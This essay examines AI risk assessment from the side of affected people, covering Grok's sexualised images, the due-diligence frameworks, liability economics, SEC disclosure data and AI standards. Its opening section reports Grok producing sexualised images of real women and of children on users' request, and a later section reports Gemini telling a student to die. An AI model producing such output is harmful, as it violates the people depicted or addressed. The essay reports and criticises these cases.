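# Assessing AI harms from the side of the people affected

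## Risk to the company and risk to people

AI risk assessment examines what harm an AI system could do, how likely that harm is, and what the company behind the system should do about it. "Risk" can mean the harm to people or the consequences for the company once people are harmed, and an assessor can list very different risks for the same event depending on which is meant. Human rights due diligence starts with the harm to people. It is a continuing process by which a company finds, prevents, tracks and accounts for the harm it does to them, and it developed around factories, mines and supply chains before anyone applied it to AI.

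### One harm, two records

In December 2025 Daisy Dixon, a philosophy lecturer at Cardiff University, began to notice altered pictures of herself on X. Users had taken photographs she had posted, in gym gear and in a bikini, and had told Grok, the chatbot built into X, to change them. The early requests concerned her hair or makeup. Later requests had Grok put her in a thong, enlarge her hips, or show her pregnant in a bikini and a wedding ring. Grok posts such images publicly, so Dixon found many of them in the comments on her own page. "Someone has hijacked your digital body," she told the news agency AFP in an interview that eNCA published as *UK woman felt 'violated, assaulted' by deepfake Grok images*. She said she wanted to hide, and then felt rage. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit watchdog, estimated that Grok produced three million sexualised images of women and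 children in 11 days.

A few months later SpaceX, the rocket company that owns Grok's developer xAI, was preparing to sell shares to the public and had to tell investors what could damage its business. It wrote in its *S-1/A*, the amended prospectus, that if Grok's output is harmful or illegal, "we could be subjected to legal liability and brand, reputational or competitive harm". PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's spicy mode as a risk* quotes a passage on Grok's "Spicy" mode, which has fewer safety filters, where the company listed regulatory scrutiny, litigation, reputational damage and "user or advertiser backlash". SpaceX also mentioned lost access to certain markets, which had already happened, according to The Star's *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026). The company had set aside $530 million for potential litigation losses,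 and complaints about sexualised images account for part of it, according to *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*.

A prospectus discloses risks publicly, much as a risk register lists them inside a company, where they are usually scored by likelihood and by consequence for the company. SpaceX's statements would make roughly one entry in such a register, with sexualised images from Grok as the risk, lawsuits, regulatory action, and lost markets and advertisers as the consequences, and a note that money has been reserved. Dixon's entry would be that strangers used Grok to make sexual pictures of her and put them under her posts, and that she wanted to disappear.

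SpaceX did acknowledge that outsiders may use its AI in ways that "threaten people's safety, financial security, or mental well-being", but it presented this danger as a cause of losses to the company. This is appropriate in a prospectus, which exists to inform investors. It becomes a problem when a company keeps no other record of the risks.

SpaceX could also remove most of its risk by settling its lawsuits within the reserve and keeping its markets, even if the pictures remained in circulation. In a complaint from November 2026, Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, the founder of MuslimGirl.com, alleges that Grok produced sexualised images of her, some with her hijab removed, and that after she reported them they were hidden from her but stayed visible to every other user. The allegations, which Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026) summarises, are unproven. If they are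 true, hiding the images from her made her less likely to complain again but left her just as exposed. Outlook India's *'Weak Safeguards Were A Feature'* (2026) reports that Virginia and Oregon have sued Elon Musk's companies over Grok's safeguards, so the company's risk is still growing.

An affected person is anyone whose life, health, rights or livelihood an AI system can harm, whether or not they use it. A third party is an affected person who is not the company, its investor or its customer. Whether Dixon was a third party is arguable because she had an account on X, but a woman with no account whose photograph somebody else uploads clearly is one. In due diligence, an adverse impact is harm to people or the environment that has happened or might happen.

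### Where human rights due diligence came from

In ordinary business, due diligence is the checking a buyer does before a purchase to protect itself from being cheated. The political scientist John Ruggie, who was the UN Secretary-General's Special Representative on human rights and business, adopted the term for checking meant to protect other people. His final report, *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), sums up his work from 2005 to 2011. On 16 June 2011, the UN Human Rights Council endorsed the principles annexed to the report. Backer notes in *Human Rights Due Diligence in the U.N. Guiding Principles* that the vote was unanimous.

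The 31 principles, each with a short commentary, rest on three pillars: the duty of states to protect people against abuse by companies, the responsibility of companies to respect human rights, and access to remedy for those whom companies harm. Remedy here means putting a harm right for the people who suffered it, by restitution, compensation, apology, correction or a guarantee against repetition. The principles apply to every company, whatever its size or sector, but create no new obligations in international law. Backer reads the text as neither requiring nor forbidding states to write due diligence into law, which left the matter to national parliaments.

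The second pillar of the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) includes due diligence, which means that a company should assess its actual and potential impacts, act on what it finds, track whether the action works, and communicate what it has done. The assessment should identify "specific impacts on specific people, given a specific context of operations". The company looks at the human rights situation before it begins an activity, works out who may be affected, lists the rights concerned, and projects how the activity could damage them. It should consult those people directly and repeat the exercise before major decisions such as a product launch or a change of policy. For an image tool like Grok's, this means asking before launch who will appear in the pictures as well as who will type the requests.

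What a company must then do depends on its part in the harm:

- If it causes the harm, it should stop.
- If it contributes to harm that another party causes, it should end its contribution and use its leverage, meaning its ability to change the other party's conduct, to reduce what remains.
- If its only tie to the harm is a business relationship, the answer depends on how much leverage it has, how much it needs the relationship, how severe the harm is for those who suffer it, and whether leaving would make things worse for them.

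The text defines human rights risks as the company's "potential adverse human rights impacts", meaning the harm it might do to people. A company may handle these risks inside its ordinary risk-management system, provided that the system goes beyond "material risks to the company itself" and includes risks to rights-holders, the UN's term for the people whose rights are at stake. According to the commentary, good due diligence should also help the company answer legal claims, though the company should not count on escaping liability that way. This is a side benefit, and the company has to carry out due diligence even where no claim is likely.

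The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy states, carries the same idea in its Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises. The guidelines date from 1976, and the OECD last revised them in 2023. They are voluntary for companies, while governments commit themselves to promoting them, and they reach beyond human rights to the environment and other matters. Their due diligence has six steps:

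1. Embed responsible business conduct in policies and management systems.
2. Identify and assess actual and potential adverse impacts.
3. Cease, prevent and mitigate them.
4. Track implementation and results.
5. Communicate how the company addresses the impacts.
6. Provide for remediation, or cooperate in it, when appropriate.

The steps run at the same time and repeat. The OECD, too, defines risk by the harm done outside the company, using the phrase "adverse impacts (i.e., risks)" in its AI guidance. Even so, a company's own losses are easily counted with that harm when nobody keeps the two apart. The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents has an entry on the Grok disclosures, *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026), that lists reputational and financial damage to SpaceX among the harms, alongside violations of rights. An AI system generated the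 entry, so it is not a statement of OECD policy.

### The French law of 2017

France was early to turn this kind of due diligence into a legal duty. In 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than a thousand people, and French legislators responded with a bill that would give parent companies a duty of vigilance. The Senate rejected it more than once, but the National Assembly gave it final approval in February 2017, and the president signed it on 27 March.

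The Assemblée nationale's *LOI no 2017-399 du 27 mars 2017 relative au devoir de vigilance* (2017) covers any company that, at the end of two consecutive financial years, employs at least 5,000 people including its French subsidiaries, or at least 10,000 including its subsidiaries worldwide. Such a company must draw up, publish and effectively carry out a vigilance plan. The plan must identify risks and prevent serious harm to human rights and fundamental freedoms, to people's health and safety, and to the environment. It extends to the companies that the parent controls, and to subcontractors and suppliers with whom there is an established commercial relationship. It does not extend to customers and users, and in Dixon's case users typed the requests.

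Every plan must contain five measures:

1. a map of risks that identifies, analyses and ranks them;
2. procedures for regularly assessing subsidiaries, subcontractors and suppliers against the map;
3. suitable actions to reduce risks or prevent serious harm;
4. a mechanism for alerts and reports about risks, which the company sets up in consultation with its representative trade unions;
5. a scheme for monitoring the measures and judging how well they work.

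The legislators also meant companies to draw up the plan together with their stakeholders, though the wording is softer than for the five measures. Set beside the international texts, the law follows most of the same path:

| OECD step | UN principle | French law |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Embed in policies | 16 | No separate measure |
| 2. Identify and assess | 18 | Risk map, regular assessments, alert mechanism |
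| 3. Cease, prevent, mitigate | 19 | Actions to reduce risks or prevent serious harm |
| 4. Track | 20 | Monitoring scheme |
| 5. Communicate | 21 | Publication of the plan and of a report on its implementation |
| 6. Remediation | 22 | Nothing in the plan; civil liability through the courts |

The last row matters most to someone already harmed. A plan can satisfy all five headings and still give that person only a way to report the harm.

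There are two routes to court. The preventive one begins with a formal notice calling on the company to meet its obligations. If the company has not done so after three months, anyone with a legitimate interest can ask a court for an injunction, even if nobody has been hurt. The court can attach a penalty payment to the injunction. A Paris court gave its first judgment on the merits in December 2023, against the postal group La Poste.

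The other route is a separate article on liability, which rests on the general fault rules of the French civil code. A company that breaches its duty of vigilance must repair the harm that compliance would have prevented. This test is demanding because the duty is one of means, so harm alone does not prove a breach, and because a claimant must also show that the breach caused the damage. Parliament had wanted penalties too, but the Constitutional Council struck them out four days before the law was signed, because terms such as "reasonable vigilance measures" and "human rights" were too vague to justify punishment. The Council kept the duties and the civil liability, as CREDA (2017) explains.

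### The six steps applied to AI

In February 2026 the OECD (2026) published its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, which applies the six steps to AI. All OECD members, 17 partner governments and the EU back it, and OECD staff call it the first internationally agreed, government-backed guidance of its kind. It is voluntary, and the OECD warns companies against using it as a blueprint for legal compliance.

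The guidance sorts companies into three groups by what they do. Suppliers of inputs provide data, code, computing power or money. Developers and operators design, build, deploy and run AI systems; this group includes xAI, and most of the practical examples concern it. Users are companies in any industry, such as banking or manufacturing, that use AI in their own business. A company can belong to several groups. For each step, the OECD lists the matching provisions in other frameworks, including the EU's AI Act and the risk management framework of the US standards institute NIST, so that a company already following one can see what it has covered.

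According to the OECD, existing frameworks cover a good deal of the work, but stakeholder engagement and remediation are "less comprehensively addressed". These are the steps in which affected people take part themselves, first by describing the harm and later by getting it remedied. A company can complete much of the remaining work internally.

The OECD also makes a business case, arguing that companies known for responsible practice find capital more easily, win better partners and avoid costly damage to their reputation. This may persuade managers, but it is an argument about risk to the company, placed at the start of a text about risk to people. It is weakest where the people harmed have no way to impose costs on the company.

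Critics have focused on the OECD's decision to be "risk-agnostic". The guidance sets out a procedure and leaves each company to identify its own priority risks, so that the text will not go out of date as the technology changes. OECD Watch, which represents civil society groups at the OECD, objects that the guidance neither lists the wide range of harms AI can do to human rights, workers, the environment and competition, nor illustrates them in any detail. It also objects that the guidance does not warn about governments using, and potentially misusing, AI, and that it only implies the gaps in other AI standards on engagement and remedy instead of spelling them out. According to Petterson's *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, the trade unions' committee at the OECD made a similar case for workers and criticised the lack of any recognition of collective bargaining.

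The OECD's reason is fair, since a list from 2020 would probably not have included a chatbot that digitally undresses people on request. The guidance does mention some particular harms, including the ill-treatment of data workers and the burden that computing places on communities, and it refers companies to court cases, incident databases, unions and affected communities for more. But a company that would rather not find a harm can consult these sources half-heartedly, whereas a list would at least oblige it to explain any omission. OECD Watch hopes that the online use cases the OECD has promised will fill some of the gap, and meanwhile advises campaigners to cite the guidance when they bring complaints about AI harms.

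## How harm to others becomes a company risk, or disappears

A company that looks for harms in good faith still has to decide which to deal with first. If it ranks them by what they would cost the company, the worst harm can end up near the bottom of the list.

Suppose a harm has probability p, would strike n people and would cost each of them h. The expected harm to people is:

p × n × h

The company bears only part of this, through compensation, fines, refunds and lost customers. The pass-through rate, q, is the share of a harm's cost to its victims that the company ends up paying. The expected cost to the company is therefore:

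p × n × q × h

An assessor who scores consequences as fines and lost revenue has already multiplied by q, even if nobody wrote it down.

### Three harms from one image service

A hypothetical company sells an image-generation service and foresees three harms, each with a 50% chance of happening in the coming year.

The service may give faulty output to 10,000 business customers, who would lose €500 each. They have contracts and can take their business elsewhere, so most of the loss would come back to the company, and q is 0.8. Users may also make sexualised fakes of 2,000 people who have never used the service, causing each of them a loss of €20,000. Few of them would recover anything from the company, so q is 0.02. So many convincing fakes may also circulate that people stop trusting even genuine news photographs. Nobody can sue over that, so q is zero.

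| Harm | Expected harm to people | q | Expected cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty output | €2.5 million | 0.8 | €2 million |
| Sexualised fakes | €20 million | 0.02 | €0.4 million |
| Lost trust in news photographs | Real, but without a price | 0 | €0 |

The fakes do eight times as much harm as the faulty output but cost the company only a fifth as much. They would rank above the faulty output in the register only if q rose above 0.1, because a tenth of €20 million is €2 million, which is what the faulty output costs the company. Lost trust counts as zero in the register, however large the loss.

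A price of €20,000 for being digitally undressed is crude, and due diligence ranks harms by severity instead. The company ranks the harms in the wrong order because strangers, unlike customers, mostly cannot make it pay. With the same prices but a q of 0.02 for every harm, the fakes would cost the company €400,000 and the faulty output €50,000. The company would still spend too little on both, but it would correctly start with the fakes.

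The pass-through rate also affects how much a company spends on prevention. In *Liability for Accidents*, a survey of the economics of liability, Shavell (2005) writes x for spending on care and p(x) for the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)h, where h is the harm an accident causes. A company that must pay for all the harm it causes minimises the same sum, so it picks that level out of self-interest. A company that pays only the share q minimises x + q × p(x)h, so it spends less on care.

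Suppose a filter costing €1 million would cut the probability of the sexualised fakes from 0.5 to 0.1. It would prevent €16 million of expected harm but save the company only €320,000, so the company would lose €680,000 by installing it. The filter would pay for itself only if q were above 0.0625.

### Why strangers recover so little

Customers pay less for a product once they know it is risky, which gives the company a reason to be careful even without lawsuits. Shavell distinguishes these customers from strangers. A woman whose photograph someone else uploads is a stranger with no purchase to withhold, so her loss affects the company mostly through the law, if at all.

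Victims may not sue if a lawsuit would cost them more than they could recover. In one of Shavell's examples, an accident that causes 100 in losses is certain to happen unless the injurer takes a precaution costing 1, which would cut the probability to one in a hundred. Suing would cost the victim 200, so the victim doesn't sue, the injurer takes no precaution, and the accident happens. If the injurer knew that the victim would sue, it would take the precaution, and the total expected cost, including the occasional lawsuit, would fall from 100 to 4. The problem is worse when a harm is spread across many people. A loss of €10 to each of a million people adds up to €10 million, but hardly anyone will go to court over €10 unless the law lets them sue together.

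The victim must also know about the harm and who caused it. A victim may never see a fake that circulates in a private chat, or may see it and not know which of a dozen services produced it. Courts traditionally hold a defendant liable only if it more likely than not caused the loss. If a fake could equally well have come from any of three services, each has a one-in-three chance of being the source, so none pays. Courts have sometimes instead divided the damages according to how likely each company is to have caused the harm, which they may estimate from market share. This can restore the incentive to take care, though market share doesn't reflect whether one company's product is safer than another's.

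A legislature may also bar the claim outright, as the US Congress largely did in 1996 for platforms whose users post harmful content.

A victim who sues and wins may still find that the injurer has no money. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) pointed out that an injurer with assets of $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, because it cannot lose more than it has. It will take too little care, and it may also take up activities it should avoid. Shavell imagines an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in damage. Insurance would help, but such an injurer has less reason to buy it. If the injurer with $30,000 bought cover for the full $100,000, 70% of the premium would go towards losses it would never have had to bear.

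The same ceiling applies to the image service. If the fakes happen, they cause €40 million of harm. A company with €4 million in assets could pay at most a tenth of that, so q could not exceed 0.1 even if all 2,000 people won full compensation. In its register, the fakes could at most rank equal to the faulty output.

In the cases so far, q is low because the law has failed in some way, but it can also be low when the law works as intended. Liability mostly depends on negligence, so a company usually pays only if it took less care than the court considers due. A company that takes due care pays nothing for the harm that remains. Shavell shows that it will then sell too much of its product, because the price leaves out that harm. An assessor who works from expected liability would correctly find no liability for the remaining harm, and would therefore count the harm itself as zero.

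### Making up for the cases that escape

Economists have proposed that if a company pays in only a fraction q of the cases in which it should, courts should multiply the damages by 1/q in the cases that do reach them, which brings the company's expected payment back to h. With q at 0.02, the multiplier is 50. If 40 of the 2,000 people shown in the fakes win their cases, each would receive €1 million instead of €20,000, and the company would pay €40 million, equal to the total harm.

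In *Punitive Damages*, Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argued on these grounds that courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if and only if the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. They acknowledged that this fits poorly with American law, which gives weight to how reprehensible the conduct was and how wealthy the defendant is. They were also not confident that such awards punish the right people in a company, since shareholders and customers often bear the cost while the employees at fault do not.

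The correction also works only in a narrow set of cases. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish the "disappearing defendant", whom nobody brings to court, from the judgment-proof one, who cannot pay the award. Multiplying damages works against the disappearing defendant, but not against a company that could not have paid even the original sum. It also doesn't help with lost trust in photographs, since no one brings a case that could lead to an award. In the example, it leaves 1,960 people without compensation.

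### Managing the reputation instead of the harm

A company can reduce p × n × q × h by reducing any of the four factors. Lowering p, n or h means fewer fakes or less damage from each, but lowering q reduces only what the fakes cost the company. It could do this through terms of use that blame users, or a complaints page that few people can find. Al-Khatahtbeh's complaint against xAI alleges something similar, that the images she reported disappeared only from her own view. If the register records only the final figure, halving q looks as good as halving p.

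Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, saw organisations moving in this direction long before generative AI. In *The Risk Management of Everything*, Power (2004) distinguishes primary risk from secondary risk. For an auditor, the primary risk is that a client's accounts are materially wrong, and the secondary risk is that the auditor loses money or reputation over them. Power argued that professions, insurers and government, whose job is to handle risks on behalf of others, were giving more and more of their attention to secondary risk. University references, one of his examples, had become so bland that employers had started hiring consultants to check on candidates. He did not blame the individuals, because avoiding blame is rational for each of them, but he saw the combined effect as a problem.

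Power's lecture offers examples rather than measurements, so it is better evidence that the mechanism exists than that it was spreading as fast as he thought. He also conceded that the distinction between primary and secondary risk may be artificial for a company whose assets are mainly its brand.

Reputation can push q up, even above 1. In 1995 Shell planned to dispose of the Brent Spar, an old oil installation, in the North Sea. Campaigners organised a boycott of its petrol stations, particularly in Germany, and the company lost money, although by its own calculations disposal at sea was the least harmful option for the environment. In Power's view, reputation inverts the accountant's idea of materiality, because a minor fine can have large consequences if the media take it up. A company worried about its reputation may therefore act on harms for which no court would make it pay. But Brent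 Spar also shows that public anger can bear little relation to the damage done, so fear of bad press makes q harder to predict without making it proportionate to the harm.

### What companies tell investors

Corporate disclosure rules also distinguish harm to others from cost to the company. Financial materiality covers risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Impact materiality covers the risk that a company's activity could seriously harm people or the environment, even if it never costs the company anything. US securities law applies the financial test, while the European Sustainability Reporting Standards apply both, an approach called double materiality.

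In November 2026, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues published *Whose Risks Count?*, which measures what the financial test leaves out. They used three public databases to collect 9,001 incidents since 2016 in which AI systems had caused harm. They also gathered 18,229 filings that 328 of the companies involved had made to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. For every incident, they checked whether the company had warned of that type of risk beforehand and whether it did so in its next filing.

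In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Filings by Alphabet, Google's parent company, covered that type of risk both before and after the incident. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Alphabet's filings contained no matching risk before or after those changes.

To compare incidents with filings, the researchers had a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, sort both into the 24 risk types of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that merges 74 earlier frameworks. The model had to support each label with a quotation. The researchers checked the labels using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Against a human coder, the model scored 0.92 on 100 incidents and 0.89 on 100 passages from filings. A second, smaller model independently coded a tenth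 of the incidents, and the two models agreed well on the type of risk (0.88–0.90) and somewhat less well on who had suffered the harm (0.76–0.83).

Only 1,901 incidents involved a company with filings both before and after. Half of these, 950, belonged to a type of risk that the company disclosed neither before the incident nor in its next filing. In 845 cases the company had disclosed the risk both times, in 99 only afterwards, and in seven only beforehand. The average hides a very uneven pattern:

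| Incidents | Share whose type of risk the company disclosed neither time |
|---|---|
| All matched incidents | 50% |
| System failures | 33% |
| Social system harms | 98% |
| Harm to individuals or organisations | 41% |
| Harm to groups | 53% |
| Harm to society | 78% |

The filings covered 67% of system failures, in which an AI system breaks down, makes errors or comes under attack. They covered 2% of social system harms, which include disinformation, surveillance, the concentration of power and damage to the supply of reliable information. Lost trust in news photographs would belong to the last of these categories. Companies did not disclose the type of risk for any of the 65 incidents in that category.

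Fraud is the closest parallel to the sexualised fakes, because users or outsiders typically commit it with the company's tools, for example by running deepfake scam advertisements on Facebook. Companies left out 42% of these incidents, even though investors might be expected to care about fraud. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that the losses fall on the victims and rarely reach the company, partly because platforms have legal immunity in the United States.

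Filings that mention a risk often describe the company as the one harmed. In 951 incidents, the company disclosed the type of risk involved at some point. For 365 of these, the relevant passages described harm only to the company, through liability, fines, lost revenue or damage to its reputation. For 525, at least one passage described harm to someone else.

### A better record since 2022

The trend is more encouraging, with the share of incidents that went undisclosed falling from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. For system failures, it fell from 61% in 2016–19 to 19% in 2024–26. It fell most for incidents that demean social groups through discrimination or toxic content, from 85% before 2024 to 3% since then. These harms fall on people outside the company, so their disclosure shows that harm to outsiders can pass the financial test.

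How much this improvement is worth depends on what counts as disclosure. Microsoft's sentence "AI algorithms may be flawed" counted as disclosing an incident in which its Bing chatbot made things up. When two models rechecked a sample of 94 covered incidents, the matched passage described the right kind of harm in 89, but almost half of those matches rested on a similarly general sentence. The share of companies that disclosed any AI harm also jumped after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, from 13% at the end of that year to 46% two years later, and disclosure rose across many types of risk at once. This suggests that companies and their lawyers were noticing AI more than particular victims. Disclosure of social system harms barely rose, with 99% undisclosed before 2024 and 96% since.

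The gap between 67% and 2% remains in several checks. To see what the rates would be if companies disclosed risks without regard to which incidents they had, the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents a thousand times, counting only warnings given beforehand. In the shuffled data, companies had warned of 54% of their system failures and 29% of their social system harms. The real figures were 62% and 1%. The gap also appears within single companies. Alphabet, for example, had warned of 66% of its system failures and none of its social system harms.

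However, the 2% figure depends on how finely the harms are sorted. When the researchers used seven broad categories instead of 24 types, the undisclosed share of social system harms dropped from 98% to 58%, compared with 33% for system failures. They defend the finer sorting by arguing that, under broad categories, a warning about inaccurate chatbots would count as a warning about damage to public information. That is reasonable, but a reader who thinks the two harms are closely related will find the result less dramatic.

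### What the filings cannot settle

Securities filings do not reliably show how a company handles risk internally. A company might keep a careful list of harms to people but leave them out of its filings because the law does not require them, or it might publish pages of warnings drafted by lawyers and do nothing with them internally.

The researchers also observed disclosures, not costs, so they did not measure q. An undisclosed harm may have cost the company nothing, it may have had a cost that the company failed to report, or the cost may have been small for a business of that size. Amazon had disclosed the relevant type of risk before only 8 of its 150 incidents and Apple before 12 of 72, and the researchers suggest that no single incident may matter much to an investor in either company. In the formula, even a harm with a high pass-through rate can become a negligible risk if the company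 is large enough.

Coverage is also limited, because 6,771 of the 9,001 incidents involved no company that files with the SEC. OpenAI is among the companies left out, although the databases link it to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet. The databases rely on press reports, so they over-represent large companies and English-speaking countries and probably miss harms to less visible people.

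The results fit the researchers' interpretation that companies disclose harms according to what those harms cost the company, but they do not prove it. They also do not show that managers are unaware of the harms they leave out.

### Do harms come back in the end?

Someone who thinks one record is enough can accept all this and still argue that q is low only for now, because people who are harmed eventually find lawyers, journalists and politicians, and the company then bears the consequences. If so, a register of long-term company risks would already include the harms to people.

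Freiberg, Rogers and Serafeim (2019) develop this idea most fully in *How ESG Issues Become Financially Material to Corporations and Their Investors*, which covers environmental, social and governance (ESG) issues in general. In an abstract from the same line of work, Serafeim (2019) describes materiality as a "process of becoming". According to a summary of the framework by the IISD, a sustainability think tank, this process depends on outsiders receiving usable information about how the interests of business and society align, on the media and campaigners having power to which politicians respond, and on companies being able to innovate.

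The OECD makes a version of the argument in its AI guidance. It says that, besides gaining capital and reputation, responsible companies can enter foreign markets without the expense of refitting their systems for each country's rules, and that corporate buyers increasingly check how a supplier manages AI risk. It calls the result a "virtuous cycle". Buyers who check their suppliers do raise q, but mainly for the harms that worry buyers, such as faulty output, and they have less reason to ask about harm to strangers in the pictures.

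Some research supports the business case. *Research on Corporate Sustainability* (Grewal and Serafeim, 2020) reviews studies suggesting that companies that improve on financially material issues also tend to do better financially. But those studies reached this result by separating the issues that matter to profits from those that do not, so they cannot show that a company also gains by attending to the rest. Serafeim also has a commercial interest in the subject. He co-founded two firms that use the framework's methodology, and Freiberg and colleagues disclose that he holds equity in both.

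Individual cases show that harm to others can later cost the company money. Meta shut down face recognition on Facebook in November 2021, eight months after a court approved a $650 million settlement over privacy in Illinois. SpaceX's litigation reserve suggests that q for sexualised images is no longer negligible. A company could also include possible changes in q in the formula before they happen. Suppose the image service sees a one-in-five chance of a new law that would raise q for the fakes from 0.02 to 0.5. The expected q is then 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.116, which raises the expected cost of the fakes to €2.32 million and moves them to the top of the register.

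So the argument can work, but it makes the ranking of a grave harm depend on a guess about legislation. With a one-in-ten chance of the new law, expected q would be 0.068 and the fakes would drop back below the faulty output, although the harm itself had not changed. The company could also improve its figures cheaply by lobbying against the law. And any payment comes after the harm, as when Meta paid for its use of face recognition after it had scanned people's faces.

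Allmendinger and colleagues examined how often a company's own incidents change what it discloses. Of the 972 occasions they counted on which a company began to disclose a type of risk, only 6% followed an incident of that type at the same company within the previous twelve months. Of the 1,049 incidents whose risk type the company had not already disclosed, 9% were followed by disclosure by the next filing. These are short periods, and a lawsuit can take years, so the figures don't refute the claim that harms to others eventually become risks to the company. They do suggest that a company relying on its financial record would learn about most of these harms late.

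For a harm such as lost trust in photographs, even a long wait may not help, because no particular person has a claim. The researchers want public authorities to make such harms expensive, for example by fining the companies responsible. This would raise q where private lawsuits cannot. But an authority can do so only once it knows about the harm, and the framework behind the business case also starts from outsiders who have usable information. Somebody has to record the harm while it still costs the company nothing. A company that records only its own losses will not have that information to give, so the process that is supposed to make a record of company losses sufficient also depends on a record of harm to others.

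It is sensible for filings to serve investors while regulators protect the public, but that division of labour does not tell a company what to record for its own use. Filings can also serve both purposes. The United States required mine operators to disclose their safety records in their financial reports, regardless of what safety problems cost the company, and injuries at the mines then fell, according to research that Allmendinger and colleagues cite.

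Requiring companies to assess their impact does not guarantee that they will give every affected group equal attention. The researchers also cite Jan Nahrstedt's study of two years of European reporting under double materiality. It found that companies were less likely to treat harm to affected communities as material than harm to their workers or consumers, even though the rules covered all three.

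## Whose risk AI standards and impact assessments measure

Standards bodies have published several methods for assessing harm from AI, and European law prescribes more, so a company that wants to record harm to people can use an existing one. The methods differ in whose harm they count, and some that count harm to people still let the company decide how much of it is acceptable.

A hypothetical developer sells employers a tool for sorting job applications. The tool wrongly rejects some qualified people because of gaps in their careers. Employers may not notice, since they only meet the applicants the tool selects, and the rejected applicants rarely learn why they were turned down. The pass-through rate is therefore close to zero, even though those applicants were harmed.

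### Risk to an organisation's objectives

ISO 31000, the general risk management standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The standard covers risks that organisations face, so in practice the objectives are the organisation's own. A developer whose system wrongly rejects applicants can therefore follow the standard whether or not it treats those rejections as a risk in themselves. If its objectives are only revenue and a good reputation, the rejections are a risk only if they could lead to lost contracts, lawsuits or bad press. If fair treatment of applicants is also an objective, every wrongful rejection counts directly.

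Under ISO 31000, the effects that count as risk can be positive or negative. That suits a company managing its own money, because a gain in one place can make up for a loss in another. It suits applicants less well, because a faster tool that wrongly rejects more of them may bring the developer a net gain that the rejected applicants don't share.

ISO/IEC 23894, which ISO published with the International Electrotechnical Commission in 2023, applies ISO 31000 to AI. It suggests objectives that a company might otherwise overlook, including fairness, safety and privacy, and it advises organisations to distinguish consequences for the business from consequences for individuals and for society. A developer that followed this advice would identify the consequences for the rejected applicants. But the standard is guidance, and the organisation still chooses its objectives.

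Two related standards go further. ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), under which companies can be certified, requires them to assess how their AI systems could affect individuals, groups and societies. ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) gives guidance on these impact assessments. ISO/IEC 42001 also requires companies to consider the results in their risk assessments, where the harm can again be understated. The developer might record 300 wrongly rejected applicants in its impact assessment, which would remain on file, but enter them in its risk assessment as a minor legal exposure.

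The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (2023) from NIST, the US standards institute, instead lists three kinds of harm. Harm to people includes damage to someone's rights, safety or economic opportunities, discrimination against a group, and damage to democratic participation. Harm to an organisation includes monetary loss and damage to its reputation. Harm to an ecosystem includes damage to the financial system, supply chains or the natural environment. The framework therefore counts harm to the rejected applicants separately from any loss to the developer.

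However, the framework has no rule for cases where preventing harm to people would cost the organisation money. NIST also lets the organisation set its own risk tolerance, which it defines as the "readiness to bear the risk in order to achieve its objectives". This definition is an odd fit for the job applicants, who bear the risk so that the developer can achieve its objectives.

The EU's AI Act is meant to protect the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals. The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's in-house science service, examined whether international standards could support the Act. According to the JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, existing international standards "tend to focus on protecting the objectives of organisations using AI". The JRC found that managing risks to those objectives differs fundamentally from addressing risks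 to individuals.

The European Commission reached a similar conclusion about ISO/IEC 42001, even though the standard includes an impact assessment. It judged the standard unsuitable for the AI Act's quality management requirement, citing "foundational differences in the understanding of the concept of 'risk'" and in the purpose of the management system. Both institutions based their judgements on the texts of the standards and did not measure whether companies that follow them do more harm than companies that follow something else.

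### A European standard for risk to people

Article 9 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually the company that develops it and sells it under its own name, to manage the system's risks throughout its life. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists high-risk uses that include sorting CVs, scoring exams, deciding who gets a loan and assisting in surgery. The provider must design and develop the system to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights as far as technically feasible, and the remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable".

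The EU's AI Act leaves much of the detail to technical standards. Once the Commission has approved a standard and cited it in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the Act. Two private European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing these standards at the Commission's request.

CEN-CENELEC's draft standard *AI Risk Management* (prEN 18228, May 2026) covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations", which is the purpose of ISO 31000. Risk in the draft combines the probability of harm with its severity, so the developer of the sorting tool would have to assess harm to the applicants, not its own legal bills.

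The draft follows the product safety tradition and is based partly on the risk standard for medical devices. The provider looks for hazards, estimates and evaluates the risks, controls them, tests the system, and keeps collecting information after the sale. The provider must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, including deliberate misuse, which matters for systems whose harms come mostly through their users.

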